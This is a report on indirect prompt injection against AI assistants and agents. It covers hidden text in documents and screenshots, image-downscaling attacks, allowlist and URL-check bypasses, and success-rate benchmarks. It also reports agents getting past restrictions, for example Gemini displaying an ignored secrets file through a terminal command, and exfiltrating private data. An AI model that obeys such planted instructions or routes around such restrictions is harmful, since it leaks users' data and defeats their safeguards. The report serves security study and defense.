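Once an agent had taken in the instructions, they could direct it to roughly any data the user could access. In its SalesBleed test, Zenity asked for company names and deal sizes, but according to Poireault it could have asked for anything the agent's search tool could access. The coding tools had settings that seemed to limit access more tightly. By default, Antigravity does not let its agent read files on a project's "ignore" list, which commonly includes the file that holds passwords and keys. This restriction blocked Gemini's file-reading tool, but Gemini then displayed the file's contents with a terminal command, which the restriction did not cover. Zenity had turned on Cursor's protection for files outside the project and found that Cursor could still read them.

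Cursor's model refused a ticket that openly asked for secret keys, citing security, but a reworded ticket that avoided the usual names for them succeeded. Zenity reports no success rate, and Willison says only that the attack works at least some of the time. Zenity's second test, on credentials stored elsewhere on the computer, is weaker evidence of a completed leak. The credentials were dummies, and the researcher had turned off automatic execution as a precaution, so Cursor prepared the request but did not send it.

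The controls on outgoing requests failed for different reasons. Atlassian lets an organisation switch off web search for Rovo, but this did not cut Rovo off from the web, as an administrator might well assume, because it left in place the tool that opens search results. That tool would open any address, including one that Rovo had composed out of private data. Anthropic's web-fetch tool for Claude blocks such addresses. Antigravity had an allowlist for its browser, but Google's default list included a public service on which anyone can create an address and watch the requests that arrive, so an attacker didn't need a server. PromptArmor's attack required the user to have switched on the browser tools, one of the product's main features, but PromptArmor also found three other leaks that did not depend on them.

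Cursor could also write the stolen secret as a comment on the Jira ticket. If the company synchronises its tickets with its support system in both directions, the comment may reach the outsider who wrote in. In this version, Cursor contacts only the company's own Jira, so a rule against contacting unknown servers would not stop the leak.

SalesBleed only partly fits the pattern because the agent itself did not contact the attacker. Agentforce checks the links and images in an answer against a list called Trusted URLs. Antipov explains that the check mishandled some forms of web address, so an image address containing customer data could pass, and the employee's browser sent the data when it loaded the image. Poireault describes the method as DNS-based. DNS turns a server's name into a numerical address, and the lookup alone can leak any data contained in the name. Agentforce sometimes showed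 the employee a message that security policy had blocked the content when the data had already been sent. The second route used Slack, whose servers fetched the attacker's address to build a link preview.

Human approval might have stopped several of these leaks, but the products required little of it. Rovo opened the page without asking, and a user who returned to the conversation afterwards would have seen the suggested ticket changes but no sign of the leak. Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent decide when a person should review its plans and commands. Users can watch an agent at work, but Antigravity encourages them to run several at once and check on them later. Zenity tested Cursor in a mode that runs tools without asking, which is a common choice because, the researcher writes, approving every call is exhausting.

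### The confused deputy

In all five cases, software used permissions it held on its user's behalf to do something a stranger wanted. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy. In the standard example, which is much older than language models, a compiler (a program that turns a programmer's code into something the computer can run) has permission to update the company's billing file. A programmer without access to that file names it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. Each permission check passed because the programmer was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write to the file.

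Rovo's permissions combined in much the same way. The user was allowed to read the tickets, and Rovo was allowed to read them for the user and to open web pages. No part of the system checked whether the instruction to put the tickets into a web address came from the user. Cato Networks (2025) had described the problem a year earlier in another connection between AI and Atlassian's products. An outsider files a support ticket, an employee's assistant processes it with the employee's permissions, and the outsider in effect uses the employee as a proxy.

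Passwords and access rules don't help much against this. 三村 (2026), in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, points out that SalesBleed required no stolen password or unauthorised login, because the agent used permissions it legitimately had. An access log would therefore show an authorised agent reading records it was allowed to read. In the same disclosure, Zenity showed that Agentforce could post phishing messages in a company's Slack threads without asking the user or clearly showing who had prompted them. Colleagues would have seen a message from an agent their own company had installed, so the attacker could exploit their trust in the agent as well as its permissions.

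The known remedy for the compiler's problem is to have the programmer's request carry the programmer's own permission to write to the named file, which the compiler then uses instead of its own. This works because the compiler can tell which file name came from the programmer. An assistant receives its user's request and the stranger's text in one context and acts on both under one login, so it has no separate caller whose permissions it could check. To apply the remedy, the surrounding software would have to track where each piece of text came from, all the way to the tool call.

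A simpler step is to give the agent fewer permissions. Matsuoka argues that even a model with a modest weakness can do substantial harm inside software that has too many permissions. For coding agents, Willison recommends credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. But some tasks require data that an attacker would want. For example, an agent that handles sales enquiries is of little use without the customer database.

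### Repaired and unrepaired cases

Salesforce has fixed two leaks that began with the same web form. In 2025 Noma Security showed that instructions in a sales enquiry could make Agentforce display an image whose address contained customers' email addresses. Salesforce's content security policy still allowed images from an expired domain, which the researchers registered. According to Willison, Salesforce fixed the policy and then introduced Trusted URLs, the check that SalesBleed bypassed a year later.

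Zenity reported SalesBleed on 1 June 2026. Poireault dates the full fix to 18 August, but Antipov and 三村 say Zenity confirmed the last repair on 21 September. Poireault's date seems to refer only to the fix for the Trusted URLs bypass, which Zenity confirmed on 19 August. On 20 August, Zenity confirmed that Slack messages correctly showed who was behind them. The September repair made Agentforce ask the user before posting in Slack. These changes close both routes for leaking data and stop the agent from posting unasked, but an attacker can still put instructions in a sales enquiry. 三村 similarly describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defence that was never a way to prevent prompt injection. Public reports give no sign that anyone used SalesBleed against a real company.

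Rovo's status is less clear because researchers reported two flaws at about the same time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* describes the one Varonis found. A single crafted link put instructions into a victim's Rovo session, much as SearchLeak did with Copilot, and Rovo's browsing agent then sent company data out to the web. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July 2026. PromptArmor had reported the other flaw, the leak through uploaded files, on 23 May, received a case number and thanks, and heard nothing more in over two months. The Hacker News (2026) found no update by 8 August and notes that it is unclear from either disclosure whether the July fix affected PromptArmor's route. PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable when it published its report almost a month after the fix, which suggests the route was still open, unless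 PromptArmor was relying on an earlier test.

Google warned Antigravity's users about data leaks when they first opened the program. PromptArmor took this to mean that Google already knew of the risk, and published without reporting the flaw privately first. Willison notes that Google listed leaks through the browser agent as a known issue and was working to fix them. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Google built Antigravity on code from another editor, Windsurf, which it had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. In November 2025, Antigravity still had flaws that Rehberger had reported to Windsurf in May.

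Cursor's team replied to Zenity within three days, on 30 June 2025. It advised users to review each outside connection before installing it, connect only to sources of trusted content, and exclude sensitive files from the agent's view. Zenity considers such exclusions a best effort, not a guarantee. Willison doubts that users can follow the advice about trusted content, because attackers have so many ways to get text in front of the model. The reports on Cursor and Antigravity both date from 2025, and either product may have changed since.

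## Why do assistants act on instructions that people cannot see in images and documents?

The user and the model seldom receive the same thing. This weakens Cursor's advice to connect only to trusted content, which assumes that a user can judge a document by looking at it. A browser or word processor displays text in the colour, size and position its author chose, but the software that prepares a document for a language model often keeps the words and drops the formatting. A white sentence on a white page then reaches the model as plainly as the title does. A model may also read lettering in a picture that is too faint for a person to notice, and software may shrink a picture before the model gets it, which can change what the picture shows.

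In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, images sent data out. A picture can also bring instructions in.

### Hidden text in documents, emails and web pages

Zenity's AgentFlayer research, which included the Cursor attack, also targeted ChatGPT's connection to Google Drive, using a Google document with instructions in tiny white type. According to The Decoder, once somebody had shared the document with a victim, ChatGPT could follow the instructions and extract data from the victim's Drive when given an ordinary request to summarise a meeting. Like EchoLeak, this attack was zero-click, and the victim never had to open the document. Notebookcheck reports that after the researchers presented the work in August 2025, some AI companies began to respond and others played down the risk.

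A month earlier, Mozilla's bug-hunting programme 0din had shown that Gemini followed hidden instructions in an email when a user asked for a summary. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation reveals Google Gemini for Workspace flaw* describes the danger as phishing, since an outsider could influence a summary that the user trusted.

Attackers can also hide text without any formatting. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes characters that most programs don't visibly display. The security company FireTail tested whether chatbots would read instructions written this way. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* lists Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek as affected, and ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude as resistant. Android Authority's *Google says it won't fix Gemini security flaw* (2025) reports that Google declined to fix the flaw and called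 it social engineering. That term normally means tricking a person into doing something unwise, and it fits badly here because the person sees no text to be suspicious of.

Invisible characters are probably the easiest hidden text to deal with, because software can delete them before the model reads the message. It has to keep a few, such as those that join emoji or shape Persian letters, but an ordinary email rarely needs long runs of them. Text that is tiny, white on a white background, behind a picture or off the edge of the page is harder to deal with, because the software must work out what a person would have seen. The software can instead give the model a picture of the displayed page rather than its underlying text. White text on white then disappears for the model as well, but an attacker can also hide instructions in pictures.

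### Faint text in Comet's screenshots

Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with a built-in assistant that can open pages and act on them. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported that Comet gave page text to its model without separating it from the user's request (discussed in Willison, 2025, *Agentic Browser Security*). Perplexity patched Comet within days, but retesting showed the patch was incomplete, according to Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions*.

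Brave's researchers then tested images in Comet, which lets a user take a screenshot of a page and ask questions about it. *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes an image containing instructions in a colour so close to the background that a person would miss them. Comet picked up the words and passed them to its model along with the user's question. The researchers suspected that Comet used optical character recognition, software that converts text in images into machine-readable text, but could not confirm it because Comet's code is not public. A filter that checked only the page's own text would have missed the instructions because they existed only as pixels.

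In the demonstration, the user asked who the author was. Willison shows in a blog entry with the same title that the instructions told Comet to look up the email address on the user's Perplexity account, then open an outside page whose URL included it. An email address is a small loss, but the assistant works inside a browser where the user may be logged in to a bank or a mailbox. Browsers normally prevent one site's code from reading another site's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. Chaikin and Sahib point out that this rule does not help here, because the assistant goes from site to site with the user's logins.

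Brave reported the flaw on 1 October 2025 and published the details on 21 October. Willison noted that Brave's account didn't make clear whether Perplexity had fixed the flaw. Brave was planning agent features for its own browser, so it had a commercial interest in the comparison and some reason to understand the problem.

The same post describes an attack on another AI browser, Fellou, that used text anyone could read. Fellou had shown some resistance to hidden instructions, but it trusted the visible content of a page. The user only had to ask it to visit the attacker's site. Fellou then sent the page to its model, and the assistant opened Gmail to find the title of a recent email, which the instructions told it to send to an outside site. A user watching the screen could have read the planted text, though perhaps not before the assistant acted on it. Hiding instructions helps an attacker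 only if someone would otherwise read the page, and people delegate browsing largely to avoid reading pages themselves.

### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Comet's user could in principle have found the words by looking closely at the picture. Resizing can make that impossible, because the full-size picture may not contain any legible words.

Developers shrink large pictures because they take more computing power to process and because most models have a maximum image size. The resizing software calculates each pixel of the smaller picture from several pixels of the original, so some detail is lost. An attacker can exploit this loss to make a picture that looks quite different once it is shrunk. *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) describes the best-known example, from a 2019 paper by Xiao and colleagues, in which a picture of sheep became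 a picture of a wolf. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020), Lohn warned that the default settings of some common computer vision systems were vulnerable.

Those attacks mostly aimed at systems that sorted pictures into categories. The attacker could make the system mislabel a picture or spoil its training data. A model that reads text in images and can call tools is a more valuable target, because the shrunken picture can contain instructions.

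Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (21 August 2025) reports successful attacks on Genspark, an AI agent, and on five products from another company, Google: Gemini's web interface, its programming interface, the Gemini CLI, Vertex AI Studio and Google Assistant on an Android phone. The security company's researchers concluded from their tests that the weakness extended far beyond these products. They did not report how often the attacks succeeded. They had to work out how each product resized pictures before attacking it, so one picture would not necessarily work on every product.

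The demonstration that leaked data used the Gemini CLI, an assistant that programmers operate by typing commands. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that automates actions across other apps. A user uploaded a harmless-looking picture, which the software shrank before the model read it. Shrinking the picture made hidden instructions legible, and the assistant followed them, using Zapier to take data from the user's Google Calendar and email it to the attacker. The user saw no preview of the smaller picture and no request for approval.

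Zapier's default configuration for the Gemini CLI marked the connection as trusted, so every tool call through it ran without the user's approval. According to AllMind AI's *Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, a secondhand summary of press coverage, Google did not consider this a vulnerability in its default configuration, because users had to override safety settings first. Both accounts can be true, since someone who accepted Zapier's defaults would have overridden Google's, perhaps without realising it.

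Vendors have since diverged in how they handle large pictures. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-6 Astra by default keeps a picture's original size unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the service rejects pictures above roughly 30 megapixels. GPT-5.4 still shrinks large pictures by default. OpenAI recommends original size for reading fine text and locating things precisely, so it may have changed the default more for accuracy than for security. Anthropic's *Vision* says that Claude's newer models receive a 4K picture shrunk to about two-thirds of its width.

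### How often image-borne instructions work

Early measurements came from medicine and involved models without tools. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) added text to images of cancers from 18 patients to make four models overlook the disease. Across 594 attacks, the text changed the result in 33 to 67 percent of cases, depending on the model. Faint or tiny text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus missed 69 percent of the cancers when the text was obvious and 14 percent when it had low contrast.

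*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) also found that less noticeable text can be less effective. In ten clips that showed bleeding, a conspicuous false caption lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100 to 77 percent, while small red text lowered it to 87 percent and a caption styled as device information lowered it to 93 percent. OpenAI's o4-mini-high, however, did equally badly with the conspicuous and device-style captions. Ten clips is a small sample, but both medical studies suggest that making text harder for people to notice sometimes makes it harder for the model to read. Resizing attacks can avoid this trade-off, because the text may be perfectly clear in the resized image that the model receives.

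Tests of agents that operate a browser or computer come closer to the leaks in this report. For *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) built 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, a messaging service and an email client. They made the planted instructions visible, assuming that the user had delegated the task and was not watching. About three-quarters of the cases involved leaking private data, often together with another unauthorised action.

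Two Claude models worked from screenshots and controlled a whole computer. Attacks on them succeeded from 0 percent of the time on the BBC site to 51 percent on the messaging service, both with Claude Sonnet 3.5. Six models in a browser-only system did worse, with attack success rates of up to 100 percent. These agents could also read the planted text in the page's code, so their results do not isolate the effect of images. Adding a warning to the system prompt helped in some combinations of model and site and hurt in others.

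Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the planted task in 97 percent of cases when the user's task was to reply to emails, but in 17 percent when it was only to summarise them. Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity between the planted task and the user's, because sending a message looks like a normal step in a task that already involves sending messages.

Attackers can also avoid suspicious wording. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used pop-ups that looked like routine sign-in notices, security checks or permission requests. The screenshot did not show where the pop-up's button led. An attack counted as successful if the agent requested a file, typed anything into the attacker's sign-in page or granted a permission, so only some of the successes resemble a data leak. Each defence was tested first on fixed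 pop-ups, then on pop-ups that another model had revised for up to ten rounds using feedback from that defence.

| Defence | Screenshot-only agent: fixed | Screenshot-only agent: revised | Browser agent: fixed | Browser agent: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
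| Worked examples of safe behaviour in the prompt | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |

SnapGuard did well against fixed pop-ups mostly because it measured how visually complex the page was, but the revised pages could evade that measure. DeAction performed better on the browser agent, but it raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. After Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on their attack pages, it stopped every attack in their test. However, it also flagged 77 percent of harmless pop-ups on the browser agent, so it had apparently learned to treat pop-ups in general as attacks.

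These agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the rates are not estimates for the best current systems. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a fall in the success rate of browser attacks, from 49 percent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 1.3 percent against Sonnet 4.6. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found success rates of 0.5 to 8.5 percent in a public competition covering 13 models and several kinds of agent. Neither set of figures separates instructions in images from instructions in text.

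### Matching the defence to the gap

Images give an attacker more places to put instructions and make human inspection and text filters less useful, but they do not give the data a new way out. The calendar entries were sent out by email, and the instructions given to Comet relied on a web address. A control on either route would work the same way whether the instructions came from an image or from text.

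Trail of Bits recommends showing users the exact picture the model will receive, including in command-line tools. Anthropic publishes the rule for a resized picture's dimensions, but a preview with the same dimensions can still have different pixels, because resizing methods differ. It is safer for the application to shrink the picture itself, show the user the result and send that same file, at a size that will not trigger further resizing. Similarly, the application can show a document's extracted text without its formatting, which would expose white or tiny type.

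A preview helps only if someone looks at it closely. It would have shown Comet's user the same faint text as before, and nobody will check every screenshot an agent takes during a long task.

Trail of Bits prefers to limit the size of uploaded images rather than shrink them. If no later step alters the image, the model then receives the same picture the user uploaded, so resizing can't reveal hidden instructions. A size limit doesn't stop instructions written in text too faint for people to see. It can also move the resizing elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, rejects oversized screenshots from computer-use tools and tells developers to shrink them in their own software first.

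Requiring the user's approval for sensitive tool calls covers more cases because it works however the instructions arrived. Trail of Bits argues that text in an image should never start such a call without the user's explicit confirmation. In the calendar demonstration, a confirmation prompt showing the email's recipient and contents would have given the user a chance to stop it. The software that carries out the call has to enforce the approval step. The instructions planted for Fellou included an order not to ask for confirmation, which would defeat this protection if the model decided when to ask.

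An assistant can reasonably ask the user to approve sending calendar data to a new recipient, because this happens rarely, but a browser assistant opens pages too often for the user to approve each one. For browsers, Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing and starting it only when the user explicitly asks. If the separate session is not logged in to the user's mail or bank, a hidden instruction can still misdirect the assistant, but the assistant cannot use those logins to collect private data.

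## Has this been used against real users, and how have vendors responded?

Researchers staged nearly all the leaks described so far, in accounts and mailboxes they controlled. These tests show that the products can leak data, but not that anyone has lost data that way. Stronger evidence would be hostile instructions on live websites and, above all, confirmed thefts from victims. Matsuoka grades published attacks on a scale that separates demonstrations from incidents. To count as a confirmed incident, an attack must, for example, have exposed users' information or damaged a real system outside a laboratory, and news coverage of a demonstration doesn't raise its grade. By that standard, public accounts of the leaks in the earlier sections identify no confirmed victim.

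### Planted instructions on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count of instructions planted in web pages, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, then reviewed the matches because many came from tutorials and articles about the subject. This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

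Targeted searches of Censys and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet, brought the total to 15,387. The extra finds can't be used to estimate how common such instructions are, but they give a fuller picture of what people are trying to achieve with them.

| Apparent aim | Planted instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
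| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total. Of the 13 aimed at data theft, nine asked for the system prompt, which is the developer's text, not the user's. Only four asked for secrets. Most of the disruptive instructions told the AI to produce random numbers or other nonsense. Site operators had put 78 percent of all the instructions into their own pages, mainly to target programs that collect web content in bulk.

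One group of defensive instructions more closely resembles the leaks in this report. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 traps for AI visitors on 18 hosts, some of which told the AI to contact an outside server, revealing that it was an AI. Such a request need not contain anything private, but an agent that makes it for a suspicious site owner might also follow an attacker's instructions to send private data.

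The instructions seldom worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them, with each page prepared in four ways. The models followed the instructions in 3.9 percent of runs when they received only the page's text, and in about 1 percent or less when they also received its code or structure. Small models given plain text followed them most often, in 8 percent of runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it. The models had no tools, so the experiment tested whether the instructions could spoil summaries, not whether they could leak data.

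Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. A search for known phrases misses unusual wording, most other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login, and a site can show its instructions only to AI visitors. The gap is larger for data theft, because many of the attacks in the earlier sections arrived in emails, support tickets or customer records rather than on public pages. A phrase search would probably have missed the EchoLeak email even if it had been posted on a website, because the text never mentioned an AI. The study is good evidence that crude attempts at theft are rare on the open web, but very weak evidence about targeted attacks on mailboxes.

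Google ran a similar search over several monthly editions of Common Crawl, each with two to three billion pages. It used Gemini to sort the candidates, and people checked the results. Most of the instructions were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to get better placement in AI answers or to keep AI agents away. Google found a small number meant to steal data, and the one example it published came from a site author running an experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

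Google also found that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish an estimate of how common such instructions are, as Khodayari and colleagues point out, so this could be a rise from a few dozen or from thousands. Google expects more and better attacks, because hijacked assistants can now do more for attackers, who are also using AI agents to cut costs.

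Security companies have found examples through their own monitoring. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes cases from live websites in *Fooling AI Agents*, by Khodayari and colleagues. These included disguised instructions and instructions that a page generates as it runs, which a search of stored pages can easily miss. Forcepoint also found live examples, which its systems flagged by stock phrases, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. These reports show that people are publishing hostile instructions. To steal data this way, an attacker would still need an assistant to read the instructions, obey them and have access to something worth stealing.

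Evidence of criminal intent is firmer in email. Barracuda found hidden instructions in phishing messages whose senders were already trying to defraud the recipients, so the instructions were unlikely to be an experiment. The messages alone don't show that any data was stolen, though. Reports of criminals using AI can also be mistaken for evidence of these attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers moving to industrial-scale use of generative models, but it mainly covers AI as the attackers' own tool rather than victims' assistants leaking data.

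### How much "no evidence of exploitation" is worth

Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that EchoLeak had not affected its customers. Adir Gruss of Aim Security, which found the flaw, agreed that there was no evidence anyone had been targeted, though he told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default settings had left most organisations open to attack until recently. The American cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation in the flaw's public record, which GCVE (2025) reproduces. CISA made that entry three days after the flaw became public, which left little time for further investigation. The Next Web reports that Microsoft also said it had no evidence of malicious use of SearchLeak.

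OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data*, an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, is almost certainly mistaken in saying that SearchLeak was exploited before Microsoft patched it and that real harm occurred. The text is AI-generated, and the OECD warns readers not to take it as its official view. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* makes clear that Varonis presented a proof of concept, not an attack it had observed. Incident counts based on such a database will therefore include some demonstrations recorded as thefts.

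How reassuring is Microsoft's statement? That depends on how likely it is that a theft would have come to light. Suppose somebody would have noticed and reported a theft with probability *d*. If nobody reports one, the odds that a theft took place fall by a factor of

1 − *d*

Someone who first put the chance of a theft at 20 percent should lower it to about 2 percent if *d* is 0.9, but only to about 18 percent if *d* is 0.1.

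For customers, *d* was probably low, because in both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak the vendor's own servers passed the data to the attacker, so the employer's logs would have shown nothing unusual. The vendor can search its own logs, but only if it recorded the addresses its servers fetched, kept those records long enough, and can tell a leak from the many ordinary requests. It also has a commercial interest in the answer. Gruss's agreement adds little evidence, since Aim presumably had no access to Microsoft's logs.

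SearchLeak left more traces for customers to find. Varonis advised them to look for Copilot search links containing encoded text or markup, and for unusual image requests to Bing, according to The Next Web. Organisations that had kept their web logs could therefore do some checking themselves.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against a large campaign than against a few careful thefts. If criminals had stolen the contents of thousands of mailboxes, some of the data would probably have turned up in extortion demands or been used to hijack accounts. A spy who stole one company's merger plans would have had good reason to keep quiet, and the company might never have connected the theft to an AI assistant.

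### A flaw, a known issue or the customer's job

Microsoft treated EchoLeak and SearchLeak as vulnerabilities it had to fix. In both cases a specific safeguard had failed on servers that only Microsoft could change, so customers could do nothing useful about it.

Google listed the browser leak in Antigravity as a known issue while it worked on a fix, and it declined to stop Gemini from reading invisible characters. The argument for calling prompt injection a standing risk is that no patch will remove it. Gavish (2026), who works on security for Google's AI products, writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on", and describes the company's defences as continuing work.

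That argument is sound for the model's tendency to follow planted text, but weaker for the route by which data leaves. Google did not need to solve prompt injection to remove one unsafe entry from Antigravity's default allowlist. OpenAI likewise called displaying images a feature in 2023, but added a check on images later that year.

Cursor's makers advised users to connect only trusted sources. This is understandable, because they do not know what each customer has connected to its ticket system or who can write to it. But the programmer who makes the connection may not know either. Trusting the company's own tickets is hardly careless when somebody else in the company may have set the system to accept outside email years earlier.

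Individual companies also respond differently to similar leaks. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, but PromptArmor reported no fix when Copilot Cowork leaked files through messages to its own user. This is probably because EchoLeak got past a filter meant to block outside links, while Cowork was designed to message its user without asking. Companies have procedures for fixing broken safeguards, but it is harder to get a product team to treat a feature that works as planned as a vulnerability, even though the victim loses the same data.

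Labeling a flaw a known issue also affects when the public learns the details. Aim held back its findings until Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak, while PromptArmor published the Antigravity leak without waiting for a fix, because Google already knew of the risk. The label can therefore lead to an attack being described publicly while it still works. When a vendor fixes a flaw quietly, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak, outsiders can't tell what changed.

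Official guidance is relevant to this dispute but doesn't settle it. In an article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C assigns most of the work to the people who build the systems, such as limiting a model's privileges and logging failed tool calls. On that view, a company building its own assistant can't wait for the model's developer to supply a complete fix. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which separates direct from indirect attacks, mainly provides a common vocabulary.

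### CVE numbers and severity scores

A leak that a vendor accepts as a vulnerability usually gets a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Some software makers can issue these numbers themselves. Microsoft reserved the number for EchoLeak on 9 April 2025, two months before it published the entry.

The catalogue was most useful when customers had to find and update faulty software on their own machines. GCVE tags EchoLeak as a flaw in a service that only the vendor hosts, so customers can do little with the entry. Automated tools still treat the entry like any other. On 16 November 2026, about eighteen months after the repair, the record listed a roughly 7 percent chance that attackers would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, as estimated by a statistical model called EPSS.

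A CVE entry normally comes with a severity score from 0 to 10, calculated with a formula called CVSS. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), classes scores from 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high, and anything above that as critical. CVSS version 3.1 has eight inputs, including whether the victim has to do anything and how badly the flaw harms confidentiality (who can read the data) and integrity (whether an attacker can alter it). Another input, "scope", records whether the damage crosses from one security area into another. It is different from the "LLM scope violation" that Ravia saw in EchoLeak.

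Microsoft and NIST both scored EchoLeak and SearchLeak, and they disagreed each time.

| | EchoLeak, Microsoft | EchoLeak, NIST | SearchLeak, Microsoft | SearchLeak, NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the victim act? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Harm to confidentiality | High | High | High | High |
| Harm to integrity | Low | None | None | None |
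| Score | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) | 6.5 (medium) | 7.5 (high) |

If the scope is unchanged, the formula adds a figure for impact to a figure for how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw. For EchoLeak, NIST's figures were

3.6 + 3.9 = 7.5

If the scope changes, the formula weighs the impact more heavily and multiplies the sum by 1.08. Microsoft's figures therefore gave

1.08 × (4.7 + 3.9) ≈ 9.3

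The change of scope alone would have raised NIST's score to 8.6. Microsoft also judged that an attacker could do slight harm to integrity, which accounts for the rest of the gap.

NIST scored SearchLeak higher than Microsoft did only because it didn't account for the click the attack requires. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes the flaw in one sentence that doesn't mention a click. NIST's analysts work mainly from that description and the public pages it links to, as NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* explains, and they assume the worst case when a vendor withholds details. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation* (2026) gives their reason as "User Interaction not identified". Varonis's account makes clear that the victim did have to click a link, so Microsoft was right on this point.

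NIST probably scored EchoLeak lower for a similar reason. Microsoft's one-sentence description mentions only the disclosure of information, and NIST has rejected a change of scope in several other Microsoft flaws because the record identified no boundary that an attacker had crossed. NIST therefore gave the same score to a leak that needed a click and one that didn't, while Microsoft's scores for the two were 2.8 points apart. The Hacker News noticed that Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak "critical" despite giving it a medium score.

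Such disagreements are not limited to AI. Microsoft and NIST agreed on 79.1 percent of the inputs for 40 Microsoft flaws that NVD compared in June 2026. For at least six of those flaws, Microsoft recorded that the victim had to act, while NIST found no sign that this was necessary.

Such second opinions will become rarer, and for many leaks the only published score may now be the vendor's own. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would no longer routinely score a flaw that already had a score from whoever submitted it. Submissions had risen by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and NIST could not keep up even though it processed nearly 42,000 in a year. It still scored SearchLeak that June, and anyone can ask it to score a particular flaw.

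Even an accurate CVSS score is little evidence of whether anyone has used the flaw. NVD warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk", and the scores it assigns leave out the optional inputs that reflect later events, such as the appearance of working attacks. The number of CVE entries doesn't show how common these leaks are either, because a vendor may never request a CVE number for a leak it regards as a known issue or a customer's mistake.

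## How often do assistants obey planted instructions, and do training and detection help?

Severity scores don't measure how likely a model is to follow a planted instruction. Developers and outside researchers test this with experiments. In the 2026 experiments, attacks on leading models succeeded from zero to more than 90 percent of the time. Much of that range comes from differences in the attackers used in the tests rather than in the models. A success rate therefore means little unless the testers also explain how they made their attacks and how many tries they allowed.

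### How the tests work

Researchers give an assistant an ordinary task, such as summarising a web page, and plant an instruction in the material it has to read. They run the task many times. The attack success rate is the share of runs in which the assistant carries out the planted instruction.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) built a test that counts only leaks. They put a made-up secret in the model's context, with a rule that it could be sent only to one trusted server, then gave the model a harmless task on a page they had written. The tools were simulated and only recorded the model's requests, so nothing left the computer. Each page with planted instructions had a matching clean page without them. An attack counted as a success only if the model leaked the secret on the planted page but not on the clean one, because a leak on both pages could not be attributed to the planted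 instructions.

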